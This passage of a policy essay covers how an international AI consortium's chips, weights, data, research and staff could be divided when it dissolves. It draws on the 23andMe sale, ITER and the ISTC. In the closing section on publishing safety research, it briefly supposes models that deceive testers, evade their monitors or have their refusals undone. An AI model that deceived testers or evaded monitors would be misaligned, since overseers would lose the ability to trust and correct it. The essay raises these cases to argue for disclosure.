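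Under the 1946 plan, other states would also have had time to respond, because a state that seized an atomic plant would still have had to make bombs. Whoever seized a data centre could be running their own programs on it within hours. But the data centre would be much less useful without the consortium's models, so encrypting the weights and spreading the hardware would work better together than separately.

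Spreading the sites also has technical drawbacks. Chips that train one model have to exchange a lot of data, and the EU requires very fast connections between the sites of a gigafactory spread over several countries. At least one site must also be large enough to count as a gigafactory by itself. That rule would help after a break-up, because the largest site could keep running if another host disconnected, but the country with that site would also gain the most by leaving.

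### Shutdown switches

Forethought's plan would give the leaders of all the founding members access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. The switches are meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres after the project develops AGI. They appear in the plan's summary but not in the draft treaty.

How well remote off switches work against an uncooperative host depends on their design. If a switch works by sending a stop command, the host can block it by cutting the cable. A safer design would make the chips stop unless they regularly received a coded permission from abroad, so that cutting the cable would shut them down. The host's engineers could still take as long as they liked to try to alter the chips or their software, but the longer they took, the less useful life the hardware would have left.

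The founders would also have to decide how many of them must agree to stop the machines. If one were enough, any of the nine governments could halt the project during an unrelated quarrel, and a hacker would need to break into only one of nine systems. If six had to agree, the United States could take over its half of the machines while the others were still consulting.

A switch that disables the chips can make seizing them less attractive, but it cannot transfer them to anyone. A founder that used it would also destroy some of its own property. The threat to do so is believable if the alternative is letting one country control AGI, but much less believable in a dispute over a few billion dollars. Someone would also have to keep issuing permission codes after the project dissolved, or the chips would stop working for everyone when the last code expired.

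### Giving up the chips on leaving

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, drafted an agreement to prevent the development of superintelligence rather than build it jointly. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen H100s in one place would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. A state that withdrew from the agreement would have to give up its large chip clusters.

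The rule removes the usual advantage of the state that holds the property. But a state that left the coalition to build more powerful AI would have a strong reason to keep its chips. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuing physical access to the monitored chips, at least at first, so the other parties would probably learn of a refusal quickly. They could then impose sanctions or, if necessary, disrupt the state's AI development. This might work against a small country, but it would be far more dangerous against the United States or China, and the coalition would already have lost one of its two leaders.

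In a consortium, the rule would be easier to accept if the departing state received its share in cash, but a small investor could still gain by keeping the hardware it hosted. In the example above, one of the eight other founders might host $2.5 billion of hardware and own equity worth $0.75 billion. On leaving, it could take $0.75 billion in cash or keep working machines worth more than three times as much. A deposit of $1.75 billion would remove the financial gain from keeping them.

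A rule for one state's withdrawal also assumes that the others stay. If the whole consortium dissolved, no coalition would be left to collect the chips or punish a host that kept them. The founders would have to name a recipient that would still exist, such as a separate inspection agency, and give it the money to move or run the hardware. If they did not, the consortium could disable the chips before it dissolved, but only if the hosts let its engineers in and the members were willing to write off $40 billion.

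## Who would receive the data, the research and the staff's knowledge

Besides weights and hardware, an AI consortium would hold information such as its training data, records of how people used its models, and research on making them more capable and safer. It would own some of this outright, but much of the rest would come from publishers, governments and individuals who had agreed only to a particular use of it.

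Copying information costs almost nothing, so members would rarely have to compete for it as they might for chips. They would have to decide, for each type of information, whether giving every member a copy would be harmless, unlawful or dangerous.

| Information | Who has a claim | If every member gets a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed data, such as news archives | The publishers | Unlawful unless the licence allows it |
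| Personal data | The people it describes | Usually unlawful without their consent or another legal basis |
| Data from governments | The government that supplied it | Harmless for weather records, dangerous for intelligence |
| Machine-generated data | The consortium, and perhaps the company whose model produced it | Possibly almost as dangerous as copying the weights |
| User records | Users and their employers | Usually unlawful, and could expose secrets |
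| Training methods | The consortium and its contractors | Dangerous for the most advanced methods |
| Safety research | The consortium | Mostly harmless, with important exceptions |
| Incident reports | The consortium, and people or companies the incident harmed | Mostly harmless without names and unrepaired flaws |

A licence to train on a news archive may cover only the consortium. Even if the consortium had only one successor, that successor would then have to negotiate a new licence with a publisher that knew how much the successor needed the archive. A transferable licence would avoid this but would probably cost more at the start.

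A consortium that dissolves should return or delete government data, but whoever receives a model's weights may still receive some of that data, because a model can memorize parts of its training data. A government that lends sensitive records should therefore have a say in who gets any model trained on them.

Machine-generated data may be the easiest item in the table to misjudge. If a strong model answers millions of questions and explains its reasoning, engineers can give another model many of the same abilities by training it to imitate the answers. Members that restricted access to the weights but shared the answers would undo much of that protection, so this data should go wherever the weights go.

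### Personal data: the sale of 23andMe

23andMe, an American company that analysed customers' DNA from saliva samples, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Three months later it had about 13 million customers, according to the *Memorandum Opinion* in which the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the company's sale. Since 2007 the company had warned customers in its privacy statement that their data might be sold with the business, and had promised that the same privacy terms would bind the buyer.

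The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (2025) wrote to the officials overseeing 23andMe's bankruptcy that any buyer should expressly agree to the company's privacy terms. 23andMe (2025) required all bidders to guarantee that they would follow its privacy policies, and it refused bids from anyone based in, or controlled by investors from, countries such as China and Russia.

Seven bidders took part in the auction in May. Regeneron, a drug company, was winning with $256 million until TTAM Research Institute offered $305 million. TTAM was a nonprofit that 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, had created to buy the business.

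More than thirty states at first objected to 23andMe's sale to TTAM, and five kept up their opposition. Those five states' laws required a genetic testing company to get each customer's separate consent before transferring genetic data. The judge agreed that bankruptcy did not excuse 23andMe from these laws, but found that the sale's structure complied with them. 23andMe would move the data to a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. The judge held that moving the data within the same group of companies did not need consent, and that the laws did not regulate who owned the subsidiary.

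An independent privacy ombudsman had recommended asking every customer for consent anyway. The judge declined to require this, partly because customers would deal with the same business, staff and privacy policy after the sale. The company could also have given TTAM ownership through a reorganization plan, which would have needed no consent but might have cost $20 million more. Customers could still delete their accounts, and about 1.9 million, roughly one in eight, did during the bankruptcy.

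The sale of 23andMe closed in July 2025 after an appeals court refused to delay it (Paul, Weiss, *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward*). That September, California asked a federal judge to undo the sale (Geoghegan, *23andMe's Ch. 11 Sale Flouted State Privacy Law, Calif. Says*, 2025). The state reached a $6 million settlement with the old company in October 2026, but it concerned a 2023 data breach, not the sale (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation*, 2026).

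The privacy terms and the ban on certain countries limited who could buy the data, while the consent laws mattered much less. TTAM offered the most money and agreed to extra privacy protections, so the judge never had to decide whether to reject a higher bid from a less trustworthy buyer.

The judge's reasoning would be most useful to a consortium that passed its personal data to one successor with the same staff and rules. It would be of little help to nine governments that each wanted a copy, because many new people would see the data and might use it for new purposes. The consortium would also find it harder to exclude a recipient because of its country if that country was a member.

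### A search collection with a single successor

The International Patent Institute in The Hague passed on a large collection without dividing or copying it. Belgium, France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded the institute in 1947, and five more countries joined later. Its staff searched earlier patents and publications to help governments judge whether an invention was new.

The International Patent Institute's collection began with the Dutch patent office's files and grew to about 12 million classified documents, according to the European Patent Office's *Übernahme des Internationalen Patentinstituts in das Europäische Patentamt* (1978). The institute could also consult another collection at the Dutch office, which gave it access to about 30 million documents in all.

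On 1 January 1978 the European Patent Organisation, which runs the European Patent Office, took over all the institute's assets, debts, staff and tasks. It also replaced the institute in agreements with member states, other organizations and outsiders. Without such agreements, a successor that receives an organization's own files may lose access to files held by others.

The collection would have been much less useful without people who knew how to search it. The institute's roughly 700 employees, including 400 search examiners, became the new office's branch in The Hague. They had been applying the office's draft search guidelines since early 1977, so they had a year's practice before the merger.

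The new office also continued the institute's searches for its former members and the public. This mattered to Turkey, which had relied on the institute for its national patents but did not join the European Patent Organisation until 2000.

An AI consortium could do the same with large collections of cleaned and labelled data. One successor would keep the data and the people who understood it, and the members would have a right to use the data without holding copies. The patent case was easier because the documents were mostly public and the governments had already agreed on a successor. The consortium's members would need to write their right to use the data into the transfer agreement, since the successor might later want to keep it for itself.

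### What ITER's members may keep using

Research results are easier to share than personal data, and the members of ITER have already agreed on how to share them. ITER is an international organization building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Its members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European atomic energy community. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) reproduces the founding treaty and its annex on information and intellectual property, which gives members the following rights.

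| Technology | For public fusion research | For commercial fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions by ITER or by members working on the project | Free, irrevocable licence | Licence on terms at least as good as outsiders get |
| Older patented technology that the project needs | Free, irrevocable licence | Owner must try to offer fair terms |
| Older trade secrets that the project needs | Owner must try to sell a licence or the finished part | Owner must try to offer fair terms |

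All these licences continue after the treaty ends or a member withdraws, although a withdrawing state must still pay its share of the construction costs. The annex specifies no new owner for ITER's own patents after dissolution, but that would matter less than usual because every member could keep using them.

ITER's rules are weakest on trade secrets, where an AI consortium would need them most because AI companies protect many of their methods this way. Under those rules, a member would have no right to a contractor's older secrets. The contractor would only have to make its best efforts to sell the member a licence or a product. The consortium would have to negotiate stronger rights before the companies started work.

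Irrevocable licences could also be dangerous. ITER's members promise to use the project's technology only for peaceful purposes, but this promise is in the main treaty, and the clause that keeps the licences in force covers only the annex. The treaty expressly extends the promise for France, which will receive the reactor for dismantling, but has no similar rule for the members after termination. The limits in the licences would remain in force, but they wouldn't cover everything members had learned.

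An AI treaty should make restrictions on use last as long as the right to use the technology. For the most dangerous training methods, it should also let an independent body cancel the licence of a state that breaks those restrictions. Cancelling a licence could stop companies in that state from selling products based on the method, though the state's engineers would still know it.

### Knowledge that leaves with the staff

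ITER owns what its staff invent, but the annex covers know-how only if someone has documented it. Much of what experienced AI researchers know is undocumented, such as which experiments failed, which warning signs during training they can ignore, and which colleague can fix a particular problem. A liquidator cannot list this knowledge or stop staff from taking it with them when they leave.

Governments faced this problem when the Soviet Union broke up. Ukraine could send its warheads to Russia by train, but scientists who knew how to design weapons could emigrate to any country that would pay them. The National Academies reported that a mid-level researcher in Russia often earned about $100 a month.

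The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia responded by signing an agreement in November 1992 to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which started work in Moscow in 1994. The centre paid weapons scientists to do civilian research in their own countries, often with foreign colleagues. Other former Soviet republics joined as recipients, and Canada, Norway and South Korea joined as donors, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*.

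The Moscow Times (2011) reported that by 2011 the centre had spent about $1 billion from foreign donors and reached tens of thousands of weapons experts. Russia was pulling out by then, and officials were negotiating to close the Moscow headquarters. The centre later moved to Kazakhstan.

An expert committee concluded in the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) that the centre had improved international security, but the centre had been working for only two years. The benefit is hard to measure because nobody knows how many scientists would have sold their skills abroad without the grants, and a scientist could accept a grant and still sell secrets. The programme was probably worth the money even if it stopped only a few people from helping to build a nuclear or biological weapon.

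Soviet scientists needed work, whereas companies and governments would compete to hire an AI consortium's staff as soon as it closed. $1 billion would have covered more than 800,000 years of Russian researchers' salaries at $100 a month. If an AI researcher cost $1 million a year, the same sum would employ 500 of them for two years.

The closest equivalent would be a research institute that hired the consortium's most knowledgeable staff to test models and develop defences against them. It would have to attract these staff with interesting work and plenty of computing power as well as pay. It should have branches in several member countries so that people would not have to move. The members could fund it from the consortium's assets before dividing the rest, since they would be less willing to pay once they were competing.

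### Limits on later employment

The consortium's contracts could also require staff to keep its secrets permanently and to wait a year or two before joining a competing AI project. Staff would be more likely to accept the wait if the consortium paid them while they waited. By then, other researchers might have discovered many of the same methods.

Enforcement would be difficult. As with the weights, the consortium would have to transfer its right to sue to another body before it dissolved. Courts also differ in what they will enforce, and California law, which covers many AI companies, voids most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Member states would probably have to pass their own laws, and even those would do little about someone who had moved to a country outside the agreement.

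In October 2022 the United States began requiring its citizens and residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, but it did not ban them from emigrating. A similar rule for AI could cover a short list of dangerous projects and leave former staff free to take most other jobs.

Restrictions work best when few people know the secret. Suppose each person who knows a dangerous method independently has a 2% chance per year of revealing it. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 98% if 200 people know the method and about 18% if ten do. The consortium could therefore achieve more by limiting access while it operated than by restricting all its employees afterwards. But secrecy slows research and makes it harder for colleagues to notice mistakes.

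### Should safety research become public?

Members would have good reasons to publish the consortium's safety research and incident reports when it closed. If one of its models had deceived testers or damaged a hospital's computers, other developers could use the report to check their own models for the same fault. The members could still use the report themselves, and they would be safer if other countries avoided the same accident.

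Closure strengthens the case for publishing the consortium's safety research, because former members that later built advanced models separately would no longer have a common safety team to warn them. Independent researchers and smaller developers could also learn from work they could never afford to repeat. ITER already has to publish its scientific results or make them widely available, after a reasonable delay to protect inventions.

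Some safety research also helps people build more capable or more dangerous systems. A method for finding errors in a model's reasoning can help engineers train the model to reason better. Research on how a model refuses harmful requests may reveal how to stop it refusing. A test of whether a model can help make a deadly virus may need questions and answers written by experts, which could also teach an amateur. An incident report might describe how a model evaded its monitors before other developers have fixed the same weakness in theirs.

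Supporters of publication can answer that leading developers will probably discover much of this themselves. That is a good argument for publishing reports of failures, which mostly show developers what to avoid. It is a weaker argument for publishing detailed training methods and dangerous tests, because less skilled outsiders could also use them and nobody could take them back.

The best default would be to publish safety research that did not reveal a dangerous method, and incident reports once the affected companies had repaired the flaws. Government testing agencies could receive the rest under strict conditions. The consortium would need to sort the material while it still had enough staff. The UN's weapons inspectors had too few staff left when they began sorting their files.

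From the start, each incident report could have a public account of what went wrong and a confidential technical annex. The annex could become public after five years unless independent reviewers gave a specific reason to keep it closed. No single member should be able to block its release, because a government embarrassed by an accident could easily call the report dangerous.
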